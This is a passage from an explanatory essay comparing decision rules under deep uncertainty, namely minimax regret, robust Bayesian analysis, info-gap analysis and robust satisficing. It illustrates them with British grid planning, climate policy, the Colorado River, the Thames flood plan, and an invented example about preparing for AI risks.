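Lobbyists can exploit this. Someone who wants heavy restriction only has to get a halt onto the list of options, without persuading anyone that it is sensible. Someone who opposes all precautions can also manipulate the list. Suppose they leave out the halt and add a crash programme to speed up AI, which gains 6,000 in the calm future but loses 300 in the serious incident and 12,000 in the catastrophe-prone future. The largest regrets are then 6,000 for no preparation, 6,050 for the package, 10,000 for restriction and 7,000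 for the crash programme, so minimising regret favours no preparation. An honest analyst could cause either result by accident, by including an extreme option for completeness or dropping one that seemed absurd.

NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, used the rule for years and knew about this weakness. Its *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review*, written after the energy regulator Ofgem raised concerns in 2016, replies that an extra option changes the result only if it is the best one in at least one future, so an option that changes the result isn't really irrelevant. That is a good reason to consider the halt if it would cut the loss from 5,000 to 1,000. But it isn't a reason to switch from the package to restriction, since adding the halt makes neither of them better or worse.

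NESO dealt with this problem by listing only options that someone could deliver. That is much harder for AI, because people disagree about whether any government could enforce a halt. Under minimax regret, the answer to that question would also determine which of two quite different measures is chosen.

### Regret in climate policy

Climate economists have used the rule because they too lack agreed probabilities. *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty* (Clarke, 2015) uses a simple model in which cutting emissions costs C and prevents a loss of L if climate change is severe and the policy works. If climate change turns out to be negligible, C is wasted, and if it is severe but the policy fails, the world suffers both C and L.

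Under maximin, nobody should cut emissions if there is any chance that the cuts will fail, because losing C + L is worse than losing L. So maximin can lead to inaction as well as extreme caution. Under minimax regret, the maximum regret is C for acting and L − C for not acting, so the world should act if L is more than twice C.

An expected value planner acts if C is less than pL, where p is the chance that action is both necessary and effective. Clarke's condition is the same as setting p to one half. With two options, a planner who refuses to name a probability therefore acts as if it were 50%. That would be strange if everyone agreed that the probability of the danger was between 0.1% and 5%.

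Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied minimax regret on a much larger scale. They built 100 possible futures by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when people could start removing carbon dioxide from the air, and five estimates of the damage from warming. They calculated the best path for cutting emissions in each future, then tested every path in every future and worked out the regrets.

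The winning path ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidates take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. With the winning path, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the futures and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C. Rennels and colleagues also gave every future the same probability and looked for the path with the highest expected welfare. That path takes nearly thirty years longer to end emissions.

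The rule leads to rapid cuts because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much causes roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The worst cases mostly come from futures in which warming slows economic growth year after year, so that the damage compounds. Economists still disagree about whether warming affects growth this way.

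When Rennels and colleagues picked the path with the smallest average regret instead of the smallest maximum regret, it also reached zero in 2050. This is puzzling because, with equal weights, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare (the two differ only by a constant), yet the two calculations gave dates almost thirty years apart. The most likely explanation is that the regret calculations were limited to the 100 candidate paths, while the welfare calculation allowed any path. If so, some of the gap comes from the list of options rather than from a greater dislike of being wrong.

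The study also assumes that governments pick a path now and never change it. A government could instead start with fast cuts and ease off if the damage proved mild, or start slowly and speed up if it proved severe. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, considers maximin often too cautious and minimax regret less conservative. That is a fair general description, but how cautious minimax regret is in practice depends on which futures and options the analyst includes.

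### How Britain chose power lines

Electricity networks are probably the best practical test of the rule, because British planners used it every year to make real recommendations. When power lines can't carry all the electricity to where people need it, the grid operator pays some generators to produce less and others to produce more. New lines reduce these payments, but they are expensive and can take longer to build than the power stations they serve. Customers pay for congestion if the operator recommends too few lines, and for lines that hardly anyone uses if it recommends too many.

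NESO's *Options Assessments* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The companies that own the network propose reinforcements.
2. NESO models the costs and benefits of each reinforcement under several scenarios for Britain's energy future, and finds the best year to complete it in each.
3. If the best year is the earliest possible one in some scenarios but not in others, there is a real decision to make now.
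4. NESO works out the total cost of every combination of going ahead and delaying, in every scenario.
5. It subtracts the lowest cost in each scenario to get the regrets, and picks the combination whose largest regret is smallest.
6. It repeats the exercise later with new information.

NESO gives an example with two reinforcements and three scenarios, with costs in millions of pounds:

| Decision | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Largest regret |
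|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead with the first, delay the second | 149 | 100 | 145 | 102 |
| Delay the first, go ahead with the second | 98 | 65 | 140 | 51 |
| Go ahead with both | 200 | 98 | 135 | 153 |
| Delay both | 47 | 68 | 150 | 15 |

Delaying both reinforcements is the best option under minimax regret, with a largest regret of £15 million. Maximin would have led NESO to go ahead with the second reinforcement, because its highest cost is £140 million, compared with £150 million for delaying both. Customers would have risked paying an extra £51 million in scenario A to save £10 million in scenario C. Minimax regret seems clearly better here, because scenario C is expensive whatever NESO does.

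In its earlier review, NESO explained why it preferred minimising regret to maximising expected value. Expected value requires somebody to give each scenario a probability, and a gas shipper would probably think a low-carbon future less likely than an offshore wind developer would. Polling more people helps only if the sample is balanced, and nobody knows what a balanced sample would be. Changing one probability could also switch the recommendation from one company's project to another's, and it would be hard to prove that anyone had cheated. NESO was reluctant to assign probabilities to policies that ministers hadn't decided yet. It rejected maximin because planning for the most demanding scenario risked "gold-plating" the network.

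NESO added that regret has a basis in psychology, since experiments show that people care about having made the wrong choice. This argument is weaker because, although people may well feel that way about their own decisions, the planners' regret doesn't change what electricity customers pay for lines and congestion.

Ofgem also worried that one very green scenario, called Gone Green, would make unnecessary lines look worthwhile under this rule. The scenarios with the greatest and the least need for new lines usually decide the result, and the one with the greatest need tends to dominate. The regret from building a useless line can't exceed what the line cost, but congestion payments have no such limit and probably rise faster as congestion gets worse.

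NESO responded with two safeguards. A committee would review recommendations that weren't clear-cut, with Ofgem's staff observing. Analysts would also use break-even analysis to calculate how likely a scenario would have to be before a line was worth building. NESO had chosen its rule partly to avoid using probabilities, but this second safeguard used them to check it.

### Adding weights to the regrets

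Mancarella, Püschel-Løvengreen and colleagues (2020) reviewed the method for the operator in *Study of advanced modelling for network planning under uncertainty*. They thought it was adequate and suited planners who dislike risk. None of the other system operators they surveyed seemed to put probabilities on scenarios either. But Mancarella and colleagues argued that leaving out probabilities amounts to giving every scenario the same weight. They proposed "least worst weighted regret", in which the planner multiplies each regret by the scenario's weight before finding the largest.

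Giving regrets equal weight isn't quite the same as thinking the scenarios equally likely. In the invented example, a planner who gives each scenario a one in three chance should choose the resilience package, which has an expected loss of 2,050 against 4,333 for restriction. That remains true when the halt is among the options, even though minimax regret then leads to restriction.

With weights of 85% for the calm future, 10% for the serious incident and 5% for the catastrophe-prone future, the package's largest weighted regret is 250 and restriction's is 3,400. The package again ranks first, even with the halt included. But the planner must now supply the probabilities that minimax regret was meant to avoid.

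By 2025 NESO was using the weighted version to test whether the same option came out best under many combinations of weights between 0 and 1. This was most useful when the regrets were close. NESO still didn't give any scenario an official probability.

### The 2025 review

NESO then began preparing a Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP), a single long-term plan for Britain's energy networks. The Energy Networks Association gives two reasons why least worst regret looked less suitable for this plan. First, NESO was moving to a single pathway for the near term, and the rule works by comparing regrets across several scenarios. Second, Britain needed to build lines before it was certain to need them, and the rule seemed too risk-averse for that.

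Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, looked for a replacement for least worst regret. They accepted that it often gives a good answer, but criticised it because its results depend on the exact choice of scenarios in ways that are hard to predict, and because it ignores that some scenarios are more likely than others. It also gives a single answer without showing how easily that answer could change.

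After a first round of screening, they compared four methods:

- Least worst regret.
- Info-gap decision theory, which looks for the option that can tolerate the largest errors in the planner's assumptions before it fails.
- Stochastic optimisation, which looks for the best option given probability distributions for the uncertain quantities.
- Robust Bayesian analysis, which compares options by expected value under every probability in a plausible range and prefers one that stays near the best throughout.

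Each method was scored from 1 to 5 on 16 criteria. Robust Bayesian analysis came first and least worst regret second. The criteria were weighted using a workshop and seven survey responses. Explainability got 19% of the weight, while managing uncertainty got 9%, the same as support and training. The scores are therefore better evidence of which method would suit NESO's staff than of which would lead to better networks.

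In a worked example, Palmer and colleagues used anonymised data for four scenarios and five possible reinforcements, A to E, which can be combined in 32 ways. Under least worst regret, the best choice was to build all five, with a largest regret of £1.5 million. They then tried many different probabilities for the four scenarios. Building all five had the lowest expected cost in 99.4% of cases, and building only A, B and C was best in most of the rest. Another option was cheaper only when one particular scenario had a probability below about 10%, and even then building all five cost less than £50,000 more than the best option.

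Palmer and colleagues then raised the cost of building all five by £10 million in one scenario, an increase of 0.04%. This changed the least worst regret recommendation to leaving out D. Robust Bayesian analysis also ranked that option first, but it was best in only 57% of cases, while building all five was best in about 43%. If planners gave the altered scenario at least a 40% chance, leaving out D was best in 84% of cases.

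It hardly matters here that such a small change could alter the recommendation. An increase of £10 million that equals 0.04% implies a total cost of about £25 billion. The expected regret from either plan was never more than £10 million, so both were very nearly the best. The main advantage of robust Bayesian analysis is that it lets planners see this, whereas someone who knew only that the recommendation had changed might think NESO had narrowly avoided a serious mistake.

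Each percentage is the share of the tested probabilities under which an option came first, which is easy to misread as the chance that the option is best. Palmer and colleagues suggest telling ministers and the public that there is, for example, "90% confidence in this being the best option". If some of the tested probabilities are far more believable than others, the share could be very different from that chance. It is safer to report how large a mistake choosing the option could be.

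NESO didn't switch methods immediately. Its March 2025 procedure, published a month after the review, kept least worst regret for an interim network plan. New Power's *New generation cost data delays NESO spatial plans* reported that this plan was due by June 2026. NESO also still used the rule in 2026 to work out how much generating capacity Britain should buy, according to the Panel of Technical Experts (2026). Since 2025 it has added a "risk premium" to the result because the calculation now includes fewer scenarios, which is another sign of how much the result depends on the scenarios chosen.

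NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026) sets out the procedure for the full plan, and Ofgem approved it conditionally in *Approval of NESO's CSNP Methodology*. NESO expects to publish the full plan by the end of 2028.

### Using a range of probabilities for AI

Robust Bayesian analysis is easy to try on the invented example. Suppose the serious incident has a 10% chance, and experts agree only that the catastrophe-prone future has a chance of between 0.5% and 10%. The expected losses are:

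| Chance of the catastrophe-prone future | No special preparation | Resilience package | Heavy restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70 | 85 | 4,005 |
| 1% | 120 | 115 | 4,010 |
| 5% | 520 | 353 | 4,050 |
| 10% | 1,020 | 650 | 4,100 |

Making no preparation is slightly better than the package at the bottom of the range, but the package is never more than about 15 worse than the best option. Making no preparation can be 370 worse, and restriction can be more than 3,900 worse. A government could therefore buy the package without settling whether the chance is 0.5% or 10%.

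Widening the range doesn't change this. If the chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, about the spread of informed estimates for an existential catastrophe, the package is at most 31 worse than the best option, while no preparation is up to 775 worse. The NESO project's Edinburgh team recommended varying the scenarios and costs as well as the probabilities. With the original range, if the serious incident might have no chance of happening, the package could be about 30 worse than the best option, which is still very little.

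Adding the full halt makes no difference either. Its expected loss is at least 8,200 throughout the original range, so it is never the best option there and doesn't change the other options' regret. It could matter only if it were the best option at some probability in the range, and in this example it is best only above 64%.

However, this works only if the planner is willing to rule out some probabilities as too high or too low to take seriously. If the planner allowed every probability, including certainty that the future is calm and certainty that it is catastrophe-prone, each option's largest shortfall would equal its largest regret. Robust Bayesian analysis would then give the same answer as minimax regret, and restriction would win again whenever the halt was on the list.

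The method can also fail to find a good compromise. If every loss in the catastrophe column is 100 times larger, the package is best when the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, but restriction is best when it is 10%. Over that range, the package can be about 6,450 worse than the best option, and restriction about 3,425 worse. The planner then needs better evidence about the probability, or a new measure that does well at both ends of that range.

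### What grid planners know that AI planners don't

Grid planners also face deep uncertainty. NESO described some of its uncertainty as Knightian, and nobody could have given it reliable odds on energy policy decades ahead. But it knew far more than AI planners do about the values in its table. It could simulate power flows through the network, forecast the cost of congestion and get engineers' estimates of the price of a line. In the worked example, a 0.04% change in one cost was enough to change the recommendation, while estimates of the cost of human extinction differ by a factor of about 100, before anyone considers how likely it is.

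Grid planners can also correct more of their mistakes. NESO can delay or cancel a project when it reviews its recommendations, and can pay generators to work around the gap if a line isn't ready in time. Customers might pay too much for years, but the country keeps its electricity supply. With AI, a catastrophe or a long delay to treatments can do irreversible harm.

Some AI preparations are much more like power lines. A hospital can get a price for backup systems, test them and review the decision every year, and a health ministry can do the same with medical stocks. For these measures, a table of expected losses over a range of probabilities is practical and gives officials a basis they can defend. The table is much less informative about a halt or a heavy restriction, where people disagree about the losses, whether the measure would work and what a government could do instead.

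A government that still wants to use minimax regret for those larger choices should at least publish the full list of options and repeat the calculation, leaving out each disputed option in turn. In the invented example, officials would see that the calculation no longer favours restriction when they leave out the halt. They could then argue openly about whether a halt is possible.

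## What makes a plan robust?

Planners who use expected value, maximin or minimax regret choose from a fixed list of options. In Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, planners revise the list. They test each option to find out how it fails, then use what they learn to write options that work in more futures.

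The method grew out of an argument about computer models of war. In 1982, as a British task force began a two-month voyage to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the institute's modellers to predict the conflict. The modellers declined because they thought their models offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what use that insight was. A better question would have been whether the models could help the British decide which forces to bring.

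### Testing plans until they fail

The method has five steps, which planners often repeat:

1. Frame the decision. List the goals, the available measures, the uncertain factors, and how the measures and factors affect the goals.
2. Run each candidate plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. Search the results for the conditions under which each plan fails.
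4. Revise the plans to cope with those conditions, often by adding a measure that starts only if a warning sign appears.
5. Test the revised plans and compare what remains.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe an early application to climate policy, in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, which allowed far too many combinations to try them all, so a search program picked 1,611 very different ones. All of these reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

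The tax alone did best if climate damage was mild and businesses took up new technology readily. Otherwise the combination did better, and it did only slightly worse in the futures where the tax alone was best. Robalino and Lempert then had the computer look for counterexamples among the inputs they had set aside, and it found none.

### The Colorado River

The US government recently used this approach for the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. The rules for running its main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026 and have not stopped the reservoirs from falling to historic lows. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), delivering more water could lower the reservoirs enough to endanger the dams' equipment, while holding more back leaves farms and cities short of water.

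Scientists expect the region to get drier, but the Bureau of Reclamation found no consensus on how fast, or on how likely different river flows are, so it didn't assign probabilities to them. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes two tests instead. One measures how wide a range of flows a plan can handle while still meeting its goals, and the other identifies the flows that make the plan fail.

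Analysts ran each plan through 400 possible sequences of river flow, according to *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses*. McNeece (2026), in *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators*, gives 1,200 futures for the January draft, perhaps because he counts scenarios for the whole river system. Several quite different plans can balance deliveries against storage if conditions improve, but in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs.

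The bureau's draft compared five plans, including carrying on without new rules. The bureau then added a sixth, a ten-year framework that sets limits and principles but leaves the detailed rules for later. On 21 August, the Interior Department (2026) adopted a ten-year framework with detailed rules for 2027 and 2028 only. *Feds impose Colorado River cuts as reservoirs hit record lows* (von Kaenel, 2026) reports that the immediate burden falls on the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada), and that the states may fight over it in court.

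It is hard to tell how much the simulations influenced this decision. The bureau said it avoided long-term rules because the seven basin states had failed to agree on any after years of talks. Supporters of Robust Decision Making hope that people who disagree about the future can still agree on a plan. But the states were also arguing about who should get less water, which no simulation can settle. The flexible framework also has a drawback for farmers and cities, who now have detailed rules for only two years, whereas the previous rules lasted about twenty.

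### How wrong can an estimate be?

Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it can be before a plan fails. The planner first chooses the largest acceptable loss, M. If û is the best estimate of an uncertain quantity u, the robustness of plan a is

h(a) = the largest h for which L(a, u) ≤ M whenever u is within h of û.

The planner picks the plan with the largest h. Suppose the government in the invented example thinks the catastrophe-prone future has a 2% chance and the serious incident a 10% chance, and will accept an expected loss of up to 500. With no special preparation, the expected loss stays within that limit until the chance of the catastrophe-prone future reaches 4.8%, and with the resilience package it stays within the limit until about 7.5%. Heavy restriction is far over the limit even at 2%. The 2% estimate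 could therefore be 2.8 percentage points too low before the loss exceeds the limit with no special preparation, and about 5.5 points too low with the package, so the package is more robust.

However, this depends on M, the largest expected loss the government will accept. If the estimated probability is 0.5% and M is only 90, doing nothing keeps the expected loss within M for probabilities up to 0.7%, but the package does so only up to about 0.59%. The package looks less robust here because its upfront cost of 50 uses up most of the 90.

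The method also needs a sensible starting estimate. When the estimated probability of an existential catastrophe could be anything from 0.1% to 20%, it seems odd to measure every error from one number. If the size of the catastrophe is also uncertain, the planner has to decide whether doubling the probability is as big an error as doubling the loss. In Robust Decision Making, the analyst spreads the test futures over the whole range and doesn't need a central estimate.

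### Where the value judgment enters

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best. Robust satisficing means choosing the plan that gives a satisfactory result across the widest range of plausible futures. The planner has to define what counts as satisfactory.

Suppose the government in the invented example decides that losses may not exceed 500 outside the catastrophe-prone future or 7,000 within it. No preparation fails because it loses 10,000 in a catastrophe. Restriction fails because it loses 4,000 even if nothing goes wrong. The package loses 50, 100 and 6,000, so it passes. Other limits give other answers:

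| Limit outside the catastrophe-prone future | Limit within it | Options that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7,000 | Resilience package |
| 500 | 5,500 | None |
| 500 | 10,000 | No special preparation and resilience package |
| 4,000 | 5,500 | Heavy restriction |

The losses are the same in every row. Two ministers could agree on all of them and still choose different options, because one would tolerate a loss of 7,000 in a catastrophe and the other only 5,500, and they can't use a model to determine which limit is right.

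A limit also hides differences between outcomes on the same side of it. In Helgeson's Boston reservoir example, a climate counts as "too dry" whether it leaves the system just short of its 95% standard or cuts the chance of meeting demand to 60%, though shortages would be much more likely in the second case.

If no plan passes, the planner can relax a limit or look for a better plan. Suppose adding narrow restrictions on AI help with dangerous biology changes the package's losses to 150, 200 and 5,400. The new plan passes the stricter test, but its loss is 100 higher than the package's in each of the milder futures and 600 lower in the catastrophe-prone one. A planner who looks only at the limits won't notice that, with a 10% chance of the serious incident, the new plan has a lower expected loss only if the chance of the catastrophe-prone future is above about 14%.

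### Does the rule rely on hidden probabilities?

A planner who can't find a plan that passes in every future might pick the one that passes in the most. With the limits at 500 and 5,500, no preparation and the package each pass in two futures out of three, and restriction passes in one. An analyst could then split the catastrophe-prone future into three (an engineered pandemic, a loss of control and a power grid collapse), with the same losses in each. Restriction would now pass in three futures out of five and rank first, although nobody would have learned anything new about the dangers.

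Counting futures this way gives each equal weight, much as if they were equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a serious challenge to robust satisficing, whose supporters recommend it for cases where nobody can defend a single set of probabilities. They point out that an influential 1972 paper on robustness acknowledged that its measure was equivalent to assuming equal probabilities and scoring each outcome as either acceptable or unacceptable.

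A planner who counts probability estimates instead of futures still needs weights. This planner calls a plan robust if its expected loss is acceptable under most plausible estimates, and "most" depends on how much weight each estimate gets. Savage objected that anyone who puts weights on several probabilities ends up with a single one. For example, someone who gives equal weight to chances of 1%, 5% and 15% is in effect using their average, 7%.

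Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the estimates is correct. Some philosophers think that when the evidence is incomplete, one should hold the whole range of estimates, and no single number within it is correct. On that view, the weights would measure how much of the range a plan can handle. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure this will persuade people, partly because researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", as if there were a correct one to find. The reply also doesn't work for a planner who counts futures, because exactly one future will happen.

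Planners can avoid some of this difficulty by reporting the conditions under which a plan fails instead of counting the scenarios in which it succeeds. They don't have to weight scenarios to report that a plan fails if more than half of developers evade the rules. Someone still has to judge whether evasion on that scale is likely enough to worry about, but that judgment is then explicit.

### Why accept "good enough"?

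Simon argued for satisficing because searching takes effort. A person selling a house can't wait for every possible buyer, so it makes sense to accept the first good offer. This doesn't explain why a planner who already has a full list of options should settle for less than the best. The rule alone could even allow a dominated option that passes. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating a pass as necessary but not sufficient, so that the planner can discard dominated options and choose among the rest on other grounds.

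Their main defence of "good enough" comes from voting theory. Imagine each plausible probability estimate as a voter. One way to choose a plan is to let each voter back only its first choice, as in most elections. Suppose 60% prefer a carbon tax with subsidies and 40% prefer the tax alone. The combination wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combination, one with larger subsidies, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax alone would win with 40%.

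The NESO project reported how often each set of power lines came first, so two nearly identical sets split the vote. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which voters back every option they find acceptable, so similar plans don't take votes from each other. This matters because planners can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

The defence works only if the standard for "acceptable" doesn't depend on which other options are available. Lempert and colleagues usually define it by regret, which does. Suppose a planner accepts any regret of up to 1,500. The resilience package passes, with a largest regret of 1,000. Adding the full halt to the list of options raises the package's largest regret to 5,000, so it fails. With fixed limits of 500 and 7,000, the package passes whether or not the halt is on the list.

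Mogensen and Thorstad also think fixed limits suit catastrophes better, because a planet that becomes uninhabitable is a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. That is true, but if every plan breaks the limit in such a future, the limit can't help anyone choose between them. Regret still shows which plan does least badly. Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to the problem of added options, though they admit that a voting method with no threshold might be better still.

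Nobody can yet check whether people who use these methods make better long-term decisions, because the long-term results aren't known. Existing studies therefore mostly look at how decision-makers use and perceive the methods.

### Four kinds of robust plan

People use "robust" for plans that work in quite different ways. A water company preparing for drought could aim for:

- Resistance: build a reservoir large enough for the worst drought it considers plausible.
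- Resilience: accept that supplies will sometimes run short, and arrange tankers and emergency connections so that they recover quickly.
- Static robustness: choose a fixed mix of storage, leak repairs and water saving that works tolerably in most climates.
- The ability to change course: start with some measures, watch the river, and add or drop others as conditions change.

Resistance can work well up to the level of danger the planners had in mind and fail badly beyond it. Heavily restricting AI is mostly resistance, and it depends on developers obeying the rules. Downtime procedures in hospitals provide resilience, which is useless against extinction because nobody would be left to recover. Spending on vaccines and hospital capacity is closer to static robustness, since it helps against both natural and engineered pandemics. A rule that tightens access to AI models when tests reveal a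 new danger lets a government adjust its policy, but only if the tests give enough warning.

These approaches can be combined. In an earlier study of the Colorado River, analysts worked out the best set of measures for each of many possible futures. They then built plans that began with the measures found in most of those sets and added others depending on how conditions developed.

### What researchers have done for AI

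*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviewed techniques for choosing between options, including Robust Decision Making, and called their suitability for the most advanced AI "largely untested". AI developers usually rely instead on capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds are based on what a model can do, but the harm also depends on who uses it and how well the targets can defend themselves.

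Several works recommend that AI planners consider many possible futures. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments use Robust Decision Making to decide which emergency capabilities to build. It favours those that would be valuable in many futures and those that offer cheap protection against the worst ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises officials to build scenarios from forecasts rather than treat the forecasts as "point estimates to optimize around". *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes generating thousands of scenarios with a software model that AI governance think tanks could share. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, teaches AI governance researchers how to use such models.

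*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that governments already match scenarios to capabilities for other emergencies, and that doing the same for AI "demands little new". This is probably true of writing the scenarios. But a simulation also has to estimate how much each measure would change the outcome, and for AI those estimates are mostly missing. Jackson, Raman and Kryś (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that regulators increasingly ask for assessments of AI's risks to society, although rigorous quantitative methods don't exist. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) finds that the field is fragmented, and argues that scenarios and estimates are of little use without each other.

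Cyberattacks are probably the best place to start. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method already used to build nine models of cyber risk. The modellers divide an attack into steps, estimate how each step would go without AI, use test results to estimate how AI changes it, and combine the estimates. A version for hospitals might vary the number of gangs, how much AI cuts the cost of an attack, how quickly hospitals update their software and how long they take to restore their records. Modellers could then compare backups, staff training and limits on AI models by the resulting deaths, cancelled operations and costs.

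Modellers could check such a simulation against past attacks, as Robalino and Lempert checked theirs against fifty years of economic history, but they have no similar record for a loss of control over AI. Robalino and Lempert also assumed that new technology would spread no faster than it ever had. That assumption was reasonable for solar panels, but in a simulation of AI it could rule out the futures that people most want to test.

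Running one model thousands of times doesn't fix this, because every run repeats the model's mistakes. If the model leaves out the connections between disasters, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the unsolved problems, every simulated future will too. A useful study would therefore need several competing models, including some by people who disagree about whether AI could escape human control. The models would also need frequent updates, because one based on last year's AI could badly underestimate what attackers can do now. Jackson and colleagues want institutions that can maintain risk models over time.

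## How did London plan for extreme sea-level rise without building for it?

London's flood planners also had to work with incomplete models. In the 2000s, climate models left out much of how ice sheets slide into the sea, so nobody could put a reliable upper limit on sea-level rise by 2100. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, still needed a long-term plan for the Thames. It chose an adaptive pathway, a sequence of possible measures in which the timing of each step depends on observed conditions. The plan includes options for a rise of more than 4 metres, but the agency hasn't built any defences on that scale.

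### What the Barrier protects

A storm over the North Sea can raise the water in the Thames estuary by 1 to 3 metres, which is most dangerous at high tide. A surge in 1953 killed people and did extensive damage in the eastern estuary. The government chose a site for a barrier at Woolwich in the late 1960s, work began in 1974, and the Queen opened the Thames Barrier in 1984, 31 years after the surge (The Greenwich Wire, 2026).

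The Barrier has ten steel gates, each weighing 3,300 tonnes, across 520 metres of river, according to the IET, an engineering institution. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that river walls upstream keep out ordinary high tides, and that operators close the Barrier when they expect a tide high enough to top those walls. The Barrier doesn't protect people downstream, so the walls there are higher. The whole system has 330 km of walls and embankments and eight other major barriers and gates.

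These defences protect about 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years. The Barrier is high enough to protect central London from a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year.

### Choosing a worst case

The Barrier's designers expected it to last until 2030. They assumed the sea would keep rising relative to the land at its historical rate, which was mostly due to south-east England sinking. Major changes to the defences take an estimated 20 to 30 years, so planners wanted a review in the early 2000s, according to climatecooperation.cn (2024). That review became the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which took six years and cost about £16 million.

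Comparing climate models didn't help much, because they shared many assumptions. Scientists also didn't know how warming would change the paths of North Atlantic storms. In 2009, British climate scientists published probabilities for the country's future temperature and rainfall but declined to give any for sea level.

The project's scientists instead used expert judgement to put together an extreme scenario. They considered the largest plausible contribution from every known source, using recent measurements, evidence of ancient sea levels and the physics of ice and oceans. They didn't account for how the contributions might be related, such as whether all of them could peak together. This gave a rise in extreme water levels of 4.2 metres by 2100. After new modelling of storm surges and a closer look at the ancient evidence, they cut it to 2.7 metres. They judged such a rise very unlikely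 but didn't estimate its probability.

The central case, from government guidance, was 0.9 metres of sea-level rise. Even this was fairly cautious, since it matched the top of the likely range in the 2009 projections.

The planners used the first extreme figure, 4.2 metres, to decide how wide a range of options to consider. At that level London would need a barrage, a dam that permanently keeps out the tide and has locks for ships. They used 0.9 metres for the detailed cost-benefit analysis, then tested the results against the revised extreme of 2.7 metres.

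In the central case, a minimum programme to maintain the defences brought £88 of benefits for every £1 spent, and there was a strong case for doing more. Upgrading or replacing the Barrier would cost between £1.6 billion and £5.3 billion, depending on the option. A new barrier further downstream at Long Reach, operating from 2070, ranked slightly above improving the old one. The long-term options ranked differently under the extreme scenario, but in both cases the agency should maintain and raise the existing walls now and postpone its decision on the Barrier.

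A government following maximin, with 4.2 metres as its worst case, might have started building the barrage. The experts would then have cut that worst case by more than a third before the project had finished. Over a longer period, the worst case is much larger. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports on a Met Office and University of Bristol study that projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100. The study's "reasonable worst-case scenario" is more than 15 metres by 2300, far beyond anything in the Thames plan.

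### One pathway, step by step

The original plan grouped its measures into several pathways. The simplest keeps the existing Barrier for as long as possible:

| Rise in water level | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| 20–30 cm | Raise smaller defences around the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Turn the Barrier's gates past their usual closed position, so that they hold back slightly higher tides, and restore high walls upstream |
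| 80–90 cm | Improve the Barrier itself and raise the downstream defences |
| About 2.3 m | The pathway reaches its limit |

Other pathways add marsh to store floodwater, a new barrier, or a barrage (a barrier with locks). The pathways don't diverge until the water has risen by more than 50 cm, and even then the agency can switch between them cheaply. It could raise the small defences first without knowing whether London would eventually need a better Barrier or a barrage.

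Engineers need thresholds that they can measure. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet about the plan, gives them as follows:

- **Downstream walls, first stage.** The agency must finish raising these by 30 or 60 cm before the 1-in-1,000-year water level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, passes 5.24 metres above the standard British reference height.
- **The Barrier's upgrade or replacement.** This must be ready before the 1-in-1,000-year level at the Barrier passes 6.5 metres. The downstream walls go up by another 1 to 1.5 metres at the same stage.
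- **Upstream walls.** The agency must raise these before the Barrier has to close more than 50 times a year on average. Beyond that, engineers wouldn't have enough time to maintain it. Higher walls let more tides pass safely, so the Barrier closes less often.

### Turning a water level into a decision date

If the agency waited until the water reached a threshold before choosing a new barrier, London would be under-protected for decades while builders worked on it. The planners therefore need a trigger, an observation they choose in advance that starts a decision or a measure. The trigger has to come early enough to cover the lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and having it work.

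If a measure has to be working when the water has risen by H, its lead time is ℓ years, and the water will rise by r a year during that time, the planners must decide when the rise reaches

H − r × ℓ.

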